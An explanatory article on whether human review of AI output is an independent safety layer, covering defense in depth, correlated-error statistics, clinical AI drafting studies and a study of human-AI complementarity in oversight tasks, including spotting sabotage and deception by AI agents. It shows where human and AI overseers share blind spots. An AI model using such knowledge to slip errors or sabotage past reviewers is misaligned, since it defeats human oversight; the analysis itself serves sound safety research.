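# Correlated errors between humans and AI assistants, and whether human review counts as an independent safety layer

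## Why does layered checking depend on independent errors?

In human review, a person checks an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. Many safety arguments treat the reviewer as a second layer of protection, on the reasoning that a mistake does harm only if the AI makes it and the reviewer misses it. The reviewer adds less protection if they tend to miss the same mistakes that the AI tends to make.

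In one example from radiology, a model drafts X-ray reports across an American health system of 12 hospitals. The draft is ready a few seconds after the X-ray, and a radiologist then checks, edits and signs it, much as a senior doctor would with a trainee's report. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the drafts cut average documentation time from 189 to 160 seconds over 11,980 X-ray studies. Other radiologists, who did not know which reports had started from a draft, rated a sample of 800 and found no difference in accuracy.

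Suppose the model overlooks a small collapsed lung. The radiologist's sign-off then protects the patient only if the radiologist notices the collapse.

### Defense in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Engineers use the term "defense in depth" for relying on several safety layers, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. A safety layer, in the strict sense, is a check that can stop an error by itself if the checks before it have failed.

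The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Fundamental Safety Principles* describe defense in depth as a series of "consecutive and independent levels of protection", and call the independent effectiveness of the levels a necessary element. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) explains that a fire, flood or earthquake can start an accident and at the same time disable the equipment meant to deal with it. Designers therefore put physical distance between backup systems, so that one fire cannot reach them all. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) warns that small modular reactors might be more prone to such common causes of failure, partly because several units on a site may share a control room or a fuel pool.

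Outside the nuclear industry, most people meet the idea through an image from Reason's *Human error* (2000), which compares safety layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that keep opening, closing and moving, and an accident gets through only when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Reason, a psychologist, counted people such as surgeons, pilots and control room operators among the slices, alongside alarms and automatic shutdowns.

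Each extra slice cuts the risk by a predictable factor if the holes open and close at random and line up only by chance. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a paper on how the metaphor works in health care, describes them this way. But Reason also wrote that mishaps fall into recurrent patterns, and that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people. Understaffing, fatigue and bad equipment can weaken several slices at once.

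*Swiss Cheese Model*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes three checks against operating on the wrong side of the body: staff label the side on the X-ray film, the surgeon marks the site when first meeting the patient, and the team compares the mark with the record in the operating room. In an emergency, a hurried technologist may mislabel the film. The surgeon may first meet the patient in the operating room, and the patient may be unconscious, so the marking is rushed or skipped. Haste has then weakened all three checks. AHRQ considers it distressingly common in health care for failures to line up this way.

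### What multiplication assumes

Some invented numbers show how much is at stake. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, so that two wrong answers are always the same wrong answer. An AI and a human checker each judge 1,000 X-rays, and each is wrong on 100 of them. If their errors are independent, the cases divide like this:

| | Checker right | Checker wrong | Total |
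| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI right | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| AI wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The joint failure rate is the share of all cases in which the AI errs and the human fails to catch the error. Here it is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The conditional miss rate is the share of the AI's errors that the human fails to catch. Here it is 10 in 100, or 10%.

The checker's errors are independent of the AI's if the checker is equally likely to be wrong whether the AI is right or wrong. In the table, the checker is wrong in 10% of cases in both rows. Multiplying 10% by 10% to get a 1% chance that both are wrong is valid only if the errors are independent.

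If both error rates stay at 10% but the checker goes wrong on exactly the X-rays that the AI gets wrong, the bottom row becomes 0 and 100. The joint failure rate rises to 10%, the same as with no checker, although the checker is as accurate as before. Adding more layers that fail on the same X-rays would not help. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) points out that ten layers, each failing 10% of the time, still let through 10% if they always fail together, compared with one in ten billion if they fail independently.

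Real pairs presumably fall somewhere in between. If both are wrong on 40 of the 1,000 X-rays, the joint failure rate is 4%, four times the 1% expected if their errors were independent. Errors are dependent whenever the joint failure rate differs from the product of the two individual rates. Here the dependence is positive because the joint rate is higher, and statisticians call the difference of 3 percentage points a covariance. Dependence can also be negative. If the human's 100 mistakes all fell on X-rays that the AI read correctly, the human would catch every one of the AI's errors. Two error rates of 10% are therefore compatible with any joint failure rate from zero to 10%.

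The 90 cases in which the AI is right and the checker is wrong are also a problem, because the checker may spoil a good report or at least waste time on it. But in those cases the two disagree, which can prompt somebody to look again. When both are wrong, they agree, so there is no visible sign of an error.

An error rate around 10% is realistic for this kind of work. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found sentence errors in 12.3% of AI-generated reports and 11.0% of reports written by radiologists. These figures give the margins of a table like the one above but not its inner cells, because they would be the same whether the two sets of errors fell on the same X-rays or on entirely different ones.

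Two judges' errors can be dependent even if neither judge influences the other. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 X-rays are so easy that neither the AI nor the checker ever misreads them, and the other 200 are so hard that each misreads half of them. Each is then wrong on about 100 X-rays, or 10% of the total. Suppose also that on any given X-ray, whether one errs has no bearing on whether the other does, which is called conditional independence. Both will still be wrong on about a quarter of the hard X-rays, which makes about 50 joint failures, or 5% of all the X-rays. Multiplying the overall error rates would have predicted 1%. The joint rate is higher because any X-ray the AI gets wrong must be a hard one, and the checker has a 50% chance of misreading those.

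### Dependence and average accuracy are different questions

How many of an AI's errors a checker catches depends on whether the checker tends to make the same errors, as well as on how often the checker is wrong. For example, suppose Anna and Ben each check the same 1,000 answers from an AI, 100 of which are wrong. Anna is wrong on only 50 cases, but all 50 are among those the AI gets wrong, so she misses 50 of its errors. Ben is wrong on 200 cases, but his errors are independent of the AI's, so he misses only 20. Ben catches more of the AI's errors even though he is wrong four times as often as Anna. He also disputes 180 correct answers, so an employer might still prefer Anna.

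Human review can still be useful when errors are correlated. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI-drafted clinical notes, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A gain this large is compatible with positive dependence between the software's errors and the reviewer's. The paper also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that is not on the page.

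A checker can catch far more errors of one type than of another. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, summarises a randomised trial in a children's emergency department, where doctors reviewed 58 AI-drafted summaries before signing them. The doctors edited 48 of the summaries and removed 18 of the 22 statements that the model had added without support, but they caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly.

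The conditional miss rate was therefore about 18% for one sort of error and 73% for the other, even though doctors from the same department were checking drafts from the same model. The counts are small and come from a single hospital, and no discrepancy in the final records was rated seriously consequential. Nobody could have worked out either figure from the doctors' general competence. Yesil also remarks that nobody can learn about the errors the doctors missed from the number of edits they made.

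The same applies to the X-ray drafts. Huang and colleagues found that radiologists later corrected 17 of the 11,980 reports that began as AI drafts, and 16 of 11,980 earlier reports written without them. These similar rates are reassuring about overall quality, but a report is corrected only if someone notices a mistake, so an error that both the model and the radiologist missed might never be counted.

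### Four routes to dependence

Human and AI errors can come to coincide in four ways:

- Some cases are hard for both, for instance because a finding is faint or the picture is poor.
- The checker's mistaken beliefs and biases may match patterns that a model has picked up from text written by people.
- Both may rely on the same faulty data, such as a mislabelled film or a wrong entry in the patient's record, which produces a shared-input failure.
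- The AI's answer may sway the checker, through automation bias (accepting a machine's output, or its silence, in place of one's own search and judgement) or through anchoring (the pull of an answer seen first on the judgement made afterwards).

A checker can make the same errors as an AI without seeing its answer. Suppose a radiologist reads a scan with the patient's record but without the AI's draft. A faint shadow is still just as faint. If the record lists the wrong operation, the radiologist and the model both receive the same false information. The radiologist may also rely on a misleading rule of thumb from medical school, which the model may have learned from the same textbooks. Hiding the draft stops the AI from influencing the radiologist, but it doesn't remove these other causes of matching errors.

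There are signs in the clinical studies that AI models and radiologists have trouble with the same cases. Huang and colleagues tested their model as an alarm for collapsed lungs that needed urgent attention, without showing the alerts to clinicians. It missed 9 of 33, and in eight of those the radiologist's own report had described the finding as "small", "suspected" or "uncertain". The true overlap may be larger, because the 33 cases came from the radiologists' reports and would not include a collapsed lung that both the radiologist and the model had overlooked.

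*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* compares doctors' omissions with a model's more directly. An audit of 50 AI-drafted notes found six with omissions. Six doctors had written up the same six cases by hand, and 21 of their 36 notes lacked the same item as the AI draft. These doctors are unlikely to leave out more than half of everything, so their omissions probably cluster in the same places as the model's. The researchers took this as a sign that the missing items had low salience and were not critical to safety. They may be right, in which case some of the omissions were hardly errors. But if an important item had low salience to both the model and the doctor, the model could leave it out and the doctor could miss the omission when checking the draft.

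Seeing an AI's answer can also influence a reviewer's judgment, sometimes strongly. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that even very experienced readers rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

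### The person as a barrier

In a human-centred design, AI advises and people decide and act. Part of its appeal is safety. The AI cannot order a treatment or move money by itself, so its mistakes take effect only if a person acts on them. The person therefore counts as a safety barrier.

Some proposals also change the AI itself. Dung and Mai describe one called Scientist AI, which would explain observations and answer questions, state its uncertainty, and not pursue goals of its own. Even an AI like this can give a wrong answer, and a person who believes the answer can act on it.

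The chance that bad advice gets past the person is the AI's error rate multiplied by the conditional miss rate. This is true by definition, whether or not the errors are independent. People assume independence when they don't know the conditional miss rate and use the person's ordinary error rate instead, such as a figure for how often radiologists misread X-rays. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time and the person is ordinarily wrong 10% of the time, this substitution gives 1%. The doctors in the discharge trial missed 20 of the 44 errors of the two sorts described above, or about 45%. At that rate, the same AI's bad advice would get past the person in 4.5% of cases.

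## How is the dependence between human and AI errors measured?

The number of AI errors that get past a checker depends on which cases are hard for each of them. Let b(x) be the probability that the AI errs on case x, and t(x) the probability that the checker misses the error if the AI makes one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses these symbols for an AI that writes software and a verifier that looks for flaws in it, but they apply to any checker.

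The probability that both fail on case x is b(x) × t(x). The joint failure rate is the average of this product over all the cases that come up in use, with common cases counting for more than rare ones. If E[...] stands for such an average, then

joint failure rate = E[b(x) t(x)] = E[b] E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The first term is the product of the two average rates. The second, the covariance, is the average of (b(x) − E[b]) × (t(x) − E[t]). Multiplying out the brackets gives E[b(x) t(x)] − E[b] E[t], so the formula is true by definition. The covariance is positive if the checker tends to be more likely than average to miss the error on cases where the AI is more likely than average to err. Anyone who multiplies the two overall error rates is assuming that the covariance is zero.

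Suppose that 80% of cases are easy and 20% are hard, that the questions have yes-or-no answers, and that the checker works without seeing the AI's answer:

| | Share of cases | AI errs | Checker misses the error | Both fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 80% | 2% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Hard | 20% | 42% | 42% | 17.64% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 10% | 3.56% |

The AI and the checker fail independently on each case, and each has an average failure rate of 10%. But their joint failure rate is 3.56%, which is 2.56 percentage points higher than the 1% obtained by multiplying the two averages. This difference is the covariance between their failure rates across cases.

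As with the easy and hard X-rays earlier, the AI's errors fall mostly on cases that are also hard for the checker. The AI makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 cases, 840 of them on hard cases. The checker misses about 356 of the 1,000 errors, a conditional miss rate of about 36%.

### Why the covariance tends to be positive

The argument comes from software engineering. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make programs more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the finished versions vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, asked what would happen if the teams really worked independently. They imagined a large population of programmers and defined the difficulty of each input as the share of programmers whose program would fail on it.

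Two programs drawn at random from that population have the same difficulty on every input, so b(x) and t(x) are the same function. The covariance of a function with itself is its variance, which is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thought this was unlikely in most applications.

They compared this to tossing two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another, 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if the tosses were independent. Seeing one tail makes the 60% condition more likely, which makes a second tail more likely. Similarly, seeing one program fail suggests that the input is difficult.

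The variation matters even when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that fail on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average. Under their model, seventeen versions must vote to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if failures are assumed to be independent.

A person and an AI are not two draws from one population, so their covariance does not have to be positive. Ghanem shows that it cannot be negative if b(x) and t(x) both never fall as the same underlying difficulty rises. A blurred X-ray or an ambiguous medical record is plausibly harder for both, but this assumption needs to be tested for each human-AI pair.

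### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of independence is reported in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a reference program.

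Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

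Some of the shared faults were misunderstandings that several programmers had reached separately. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in pure mathematics but can fail when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, checking whether three points lie on a straight line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Studying at different universities did not prevent shared faults, since all the common faults in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities. The programmer with the most experience of such systems also shared several faults with others.

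Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result held for one application, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that redundancy still helped in the same data, where groups of three programs deciding by majority were on average ten times as reliable as single programs. But some of those groups were less reliable than some of the single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

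*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the experiment with 48 versions written by AI systems. According to Ghanem, the versions again often failed together, mainly where the specification was hard or ambiguous, but a vote among three of them cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

### Can the covariance be negative?

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that must use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing techniques. Each method has its own difficulty function. If the inputs that are hard under one method are easy under the other, the covariance between the two functions is negative, and the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

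The same thing could happen with a person and an AI. Suppose the AI from the example above had a different checker, who missed 2% of errors on hard cases but was careless with easy ones and missed 12%. The checker's average would still be 10%, but the joint failure rate would fall to 0.36%, about a tenth of the rate with the first checker.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) offers weak evidence that people and AI sometimes struggle with different kinds of task. People tended to score higher on the kinds where models scored lower, with a rank correlation of −0.64. But that correlation compares averages for 19 categories, so people and models could still fail the same items within a category.

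Littlewood and colleagues doubted that the negative case had much practical use. They wrote that it might be "little more than an interesting mathematical curiosity" because nobody could justify assuming it for a real system. Littlewood and Miller did find a negative correlation in one data set, but it came from an experiment with deliberately inserted errors, and the 2001 review calls it rather contrived.

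Making the second judge more different from the first helps even if the covariance of their errors stays positive, as long as the covariance gets smaller and the second judge is no less reliable. A very different judge who is much less reliable may let more errors through than a similar judge who is good.

### Two models of a reader with a computer aid

So far the checker has worked without seeing the AI's answer. In practice people usually see it, and it may change how they look at the case. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, analysed this problem in breast screening, where computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a medical image for a human reader. They looked only at patients who have cancer, so the reader can fail only by not recalling the patient for further tests.

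Their first model follows the procedure that the software's designers had in mind. The reader examines the X-rays alone, then looks at the software's marks and reconsiders. The work has two parts: detecting a suspicious feature, which either the reader or the software can do, and classifying it as a probable cancer or not, which only the reader does. Because detection fails only if both overlook the feature, engineers call this arrangement parallel. If all the failures are independent,

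P(failure) = P(Mf) P(Hmiss) + P(Hmisclass) × [1 − P(Mf) P(Hmiss)]

where Mf means that the machine fails to mark the cancer, Hmiss that the human overlooks it, and Hmisclass that the human looks at it and makes the wrong call. The attraction of this model is that each part could be measured separately. There were plenty of data on how often unaided readers overlook cancers, for instance.

Strigini and colleagues judged this model unsuitable. They did not expect independence to hold, because even a reader who looks first without the marks may overlook the same faint features as the software, which adds a covariance to the first term. They also saw no way to measure detection and classification separately, because readers may not carry them out as separate steps. A reader might also classify a feature differently depending on whether the reader or the software noticed it. Finally, nothing in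 the clinic forces readers to look without the marks first. They may look at the X-ray and the marks together, perhaps without realising it, and then the figures for unaided readers may not apply.

The second model is sequential: the software's output goes into the reader's decision, and the model makes no assumption about how.

P(Hf) = P(Hf|Ms) P(Ms) + P(Hf|Mf) P(Mf)

Here Hf means that the human's final decision is wrong, and Ms that the machine succeeds. The vertical bar means "given that", so P(Hf|Mf), the conditional miss rate, is the probability that the reader fails when the software has failed. The first term covers cancers that the software marked but the reader dismissed. The second term as a whole is the joint failure rate. The formula is general, but using it requires measuring both conditional probabilities with readers who are using the software.

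Strigini and colleagues illustrated the model with invented figures of a realistic size:

| | Software misses the cancer | Reader fails if software missed it | Reader fails if software marked it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy cases | 7% | 18% | 14% |
| Difficult cases | 41% | 90% | 40% |

In one hypothetical example, 20% of the cases in a trial are difficult, compared with 10% in ordinary practice. The overall failure rate is then 23.5% in the trial and 18.9% in practice. The conditional miss rate falls even more, from about 61% to 46%, although the software and the reader are the same. A conditional miss rate therefore depends on the mix of cases as well as on the software and the reader.

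In the same example, designers would prevent more failures by improving the software on difficult cancers than on easy ones, even though difficult cancers are much rarer. Making the software ten times less likely to miss difficult cancers lowers the failure rate in practice from 18.9% to 17.1%, while the same improvement on easy cancers lowers it only to 18.7%. The reader does almost as well on easy cases without the software's help, but on difficult cases the reader's chance of failing rises by 50 percentage points when the software misses the cancer.

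### Putting a number on the overlap

Several measures express dependence as a single number. The simplest is the excess joint error, the joint failure rate minus the product of the two error rates. In the worked example it is 2.56 percentage points, the same as the covariance.

The phi correlation rescales this excess. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two columns of data in which 1 stands for an error and 0 for a correct answer. If the error rates are p₁ and p₂,

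phi = (joint failure rate − p₁p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

This gives 0.0256 / 0.09, or about 0.28, for the worked example. For comparison, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports 0.41 for pairs of humans and models on one set of questions.

The joint failure rate also cannot exceed the smaller of the two error rates, because both judges can be wrong only when the better one is. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the example of error rates of 10% and 5%. Independence predicts a joint rate of 0.5%, but it could be as high as 5%. Someone who knows only the two error rates and wants to be safe has to assume this maximum, which means assuming that the weaker judge catches none of the better judge's errors. With these rates, phi cannot exceed about 0.69 even if the weaker judge makes every error the better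 one makes, so Gorbett and colleagues also divide phi by its highest possible value.

Another approach starts from agreement. Two judges who are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of cases by chance alone. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe an established measure called error consistency that corrects for this:

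error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

"Agreement" here means that the human and the AI are both right or both wrong. In the worked example, agreement is 87.12%, so the measure is (0.8712 − 0.82) / 0.18, which is again about 0.28. The measure equals phi whenever the two error rates are equal.

On questions with more than two possible answers, error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. This is a flaw for studying oversight, because different wrong answers would at least alert someone to a problem. Goel and colleagues therefore propose CAPA, a chance-adjusted measure of agreement on mistakes that counts different wrong answers as disagreement and can also account for a model's confidence. On yes-or-no questions, CAPA reduces to error consistency if it uses only the final answers.

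*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler statistic, the rate at which two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This works for multiple-choice tests, but on yes-or-no questions the rate is always 100% because there is only one wrong answer. On any test, it doesn't measure how often both models are wrong.

Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio comes closest to measuring what a safety engineer wants to know. It divides the observed joint failure rate by the rate expected if the failures were independent. Equivalently, it is the checker's miss rate on the AI's own errors divided by the checker's miss rate on errors inserted by someone else. A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent, and the ratio in the worked example is 3.56.

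With both error rates at 10%, the measures compare as follows:

| | Independent errors | Worked example | Checker strong on hard cases | Identical errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint failure rate | 1% | 3.56% | 0.36% | 10% |
| Conditional miss rate | 10% | 36% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Excess joint error (percentage points) | 0 | 2.56 | −0.64 | 9 |
| Phi | 0 | 0.28 | −0.07 | 1 |
| Chance-adjusted agreement | 0 | 0.28 | −0.07 | 1 |
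| Coincident-failure ratio | 1 | 3.56 | 0.36 | 10 |

Even a low phi can mean that the checker misses many more errors than independence would predict, especially when errors are rare. Here, a phi of 0.28 means that it misses more than three times as many. If the AI and the checker were each wrong on only 1% of cases and phi were still 0.28, the checker would miss about 29% of the AI's errors, compared with 1% under independence. Multiplying error rates is therefore most dangerous when both judges are very reliable, because the product is then very small and looks most impressive.

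A lower phi does not guarantee fewer joint failures, because joint failures also depend on the error rates. In one comparison, Gorbett and colleagues found an average phi of 0.36 for pairs of AI models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the same, at 9.8% and 8.9%.

### Which error rate belongs to the checker?

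"The checker's error rate" could mean any of three rates. The first is how often the checker is wrong when working alone. The second is how often the checker makes the wrong final decision after seeing the AI's advice. The third, the conditional miss rate, counts only the cases in which the AI was wrong.

Seeing the AI's answers first can lower a human checker's overall error rate but raise the share of the AI's errors that the checker misses. Suppose the AI gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong. The checker, working alone, also gets 100 wrong, including 36 of the cases the AI got wrong. Now suppose that when the checker sees the AI's answers first, the checker's errors fall from 64 to 15 on the 900 cases the AI got right, but rise from 36 to 60 on the 100 it got wrong. The checker's overall error rate falls from 10% to 7.5%, but the checker is a worse safety layer, missing 60% of the AI's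 errors instead of 36%.

Advice from the AI can also raise the maximum rate of joint failure. A reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time alone, but who copies every answer from an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, will fail together with it in 10% of cases. The smaller of the two error rates is a valid upper limit on joint failures only if the reviewer's rate is measured under the procedure actually in use.

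Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, separate these by recording whether the unaided human judgement, the AI's output and the final decision were each right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. In the example, if the checker still makes all 36 of the errors they would have made alone, the 60 misses consist of 36 cases in which all three were wrong and 24 in which the checker would have been right without the AI. Campagner and colleagues link the second pattern to automation bias. A study can separate the two groups only if it has an unaided judgement for the same cases.

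Their mathematics assumes that human and AI judgements are independent once the true answer is known, which they describe as an idealised setting where neither sees the other's output. Hiding the outputs does not by itself make the judgements independent in this sense. In the worked example, neither judge sees the other's answer, but among patients who all have the same disease, both would still tend to misdiagnose the same ones because some are harder to diagnose.

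### The trouble with planted errors

One way to measure the conditional miss rate is to plant errors in the AI's output and count how many the checker finds. This is convenient because the tester knows where the errors are. But planted errors may differ in kind from the AI's own, so the result may not show how well the checker catches the errors the AI makes.

If a tester plants errors evenly across the cases in the worked example, 80% land on easy cases and 20% on hard ones, and the checker misses 10% of them. The checker misses 36% of the AI's own errors, because those fall mostly on hard cases. The test would therefore understate the checker's miss rate on AI errors by a factor of more than three. The coincident-failure ratio measures this gap. A test that used only very subtle errors would overstate the miss rate.

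The tester can partly correct for this by planting errors in the same proportions as the AI makes them, which in this example means planting 84% on hard cases. That requires knowing a good deal about the AI's errors beforehand. "Hard" is also a crude label, because a planted error on a hard case may still be easier to spot than the plausible mistake the AI would have made there.

Planting errors can also change how the checker behaves. A checker who sees an error every few minutes may well check more carefully than one who sees a few a year. Strigini and colleagues raised a similar worry about trials of breast-screening software. Cancer is found in less than 1% of the screened population, but the trials include a much higher proportion of cancers, which may affect how readers perform.

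Researchers can also collect errors the AI actually made and count how many the checker missed. They then need correct answers from another source, such as a biopsy or a later scan. If the answers come from a panel of experts who share the checker's blind spots, some errors missed by both the AI and the checker will be counted as correct answers, and the measured dependence will be too low. Knight and Leveson faced the same problem with their reference program. They thought it very unlikely that all 28 programs shared an undetected fault, and noted that any such fault would strengthen their conclusion.

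Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of the errors two AI models share without knowing the correct answers. They present a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both share an error. The count of such cases gives a minimum for the joint failure rate, because it leaves out cases where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. Human checkers would seldom accept two plainly contradictory statements, so the method would probably miss most of the errors they share with a model.

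## How much do human and AI errors overlap in practice?

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues measured how much human and AI errors overlap by giving the same questions to people and AI models separately. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 questions from eight data sets. The questions resemble decisions that someone overseeing an AI might face, such as whether a household robot should refuse a task or whether an assistant's message is deceptive.

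Three people answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the verdict of a committee. The committees were right on 62.5% of the questions and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%:

| | Committee right | Committee wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet right | 49.8% | 15.5% | 65.3% |
| Sonnet wrong | 12.7% | 22.0% | 34.7% |
| Total | 62.5% | 37.5% | 100% |

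If their errors had been independent, Sonnet and the committees would both have been wrong on about 13% of the questions, but they were both wrong on 22%. The committees were wrong on 24% of the questions that Sonnet got right and on 63% of those it got wrong. Some of the errors on the same question may still have shown up as disagreements, because some questions had more than two possible answers and so allowed different wrong answers.

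The table also shows that the people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so anyone who always knew which of the two to trust would have scored 78.0%.

People were also a better complement to Sonnet than a second AI was. The phi correlation between errors was about 0.41 between a human committee and a model, but 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The committees were slightly less accurate overall than Gemini, yet they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight data sets. On all eight, people correctly answered some questions that both models missed.

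### The overlap varies by task

Shi and colleagues give separate accuracies for each data set on 3,163 test questions. From these one can work out how often the committees were wrong on the questions that Sonnet got wrong:

| Task | Questions | Sonnet wrong | Committee wrong | Committee wrong when Sonnet is wrong | Phi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing unsafe robot tasks | 511 | 22% | 15% | 54% | 0.57 |
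| Cultural knowledge | 1,227 | 27% | 29% | 60% | 0.42 |
| Spotting deceptive messages | 371 | 53% | 53% | 72% | 0.41 |
| Reasoning and language puzzles | 238 | 51% | 60% | 78% | 0.37 |
| Facts that need a web search | 240 | 19% | 20% | 47% | 0.33 |
| Predicting which reply a user preferred | 412 | 47% | 54% | 64% | 0.18 |
| Spotting sabotage by AI agents | 106 | 31% | 39% | 48% | about 0.1 |
| Bias and fairness | 58 | 16% | 62% | 56% | −0.06 |

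If the errors were independent, the fourth and fifth columns would match. The gap is widest for the robot tasks, where the committees did best, so multiplying the error rates would be least accurate there. The committees were wrong on only 15% of these tasks overall, but on 54% of the ones that Sonnet got wrong, about 3.5 times as many as expected under independence.

The one negative figure, for bias and fairness, comes from only nine Sonnet errors, so it is weak evidence that the errors fall on different questions.

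Only about a fifth of the excess joint error arises because some data sets were harder than others for both people and Sonnet. The rest arises within data sets, where people and Sonnet tended to get the same questions wrong.

The direction of the errors also matters. On robot tasks that name specific objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while the reverse happened only twice. Sonnet correctly accepted 15 safe tasks that people refused. People would be useful for stopping unsafe tasks that a model like this accepts. But in a set of questions about insider trading, Sonnet caught four deceptive messages that people missed, and people caught none that Sonnet missed. There, people helped mostly by clearing 31 honest messages that Sonnet had wrongly flagged.

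There are several reasons not to carry these numbers straight over to a workplace:

- The raters were online workers, not specialists checking work in their own field.
- A committee of three is usually better than one reviewer. On the cultural questions, individual raters were right 60% of the time and committees 71%.
- Shi and colleagues left out tasks on which a screening model scored 70% or more, because they wanted room for improvement. The results therefore describe tasks that are hard for AI, and neither Sonnet 4.6 nor Gemini 3 Flash is among the strongest models now.
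- Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key.

Errors in the answer key could inflate the measured dependence a good deal, because a question counts as a joint failure when the key is wrong and both the people and the AI give the true answer. Shi and colleagues required at least 90% of the labels in each data set to be right, so up to 10% could be wrong. They found that one transcript labeled innocent did contain the data theft a model had pointed out, and they call the "refuse" label on one robot task, slicing a potato without guidance, debatable. The people and the AI were both marked wrong on only 12% of the robot tasks, so a modest number of bad labels could account for a large part of the overlap there.

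### What happened when people had AI help

Other raters answered the same questions with AI assistance. In one setup, Sonnet suggested up to three possible answers, with short reasons, in random order. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in answers to those where its repeated attempts mostly agreed.

Average accuracy changed little, from 62.5% for people working alone to 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks. But the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when they had its help, and from 36.2% to 21.8% on those that Gemini got wrong when they had Gemini's. On the questions that the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini, which offset most of the loss with Sonnet and all of it with Gemini.

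These figures imply that phi rose from about 0.4 to between 0.6 and 0.7. The assisted people's errors overlapped with the models' errors at least as much as the two models' errors overlapped with each other.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies with different participants, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. They also compared people's answers with the answers each model gave on its own, which were not always the advice people saw. For the cultural and factual questions, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting.

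The way people typed their answers could also distort the comparison. On the cultural questions, the software at first discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because of their format, but only 0.08% of those given with Gemini's subtasks. This difference accounted for most of the subtask method's apparent advantage on those questions until the researchers corrected the problem.

### Why choosing between the human and the AI gained little

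If people and AI often correct each other's errors, it should help to use the human's answer on some questions and the AI's on others, which Shi and colleagues call routing. A perfect router would have gained more than ten percentage points. They tested 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination with hindsight, routing averaged 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two sources throughout.

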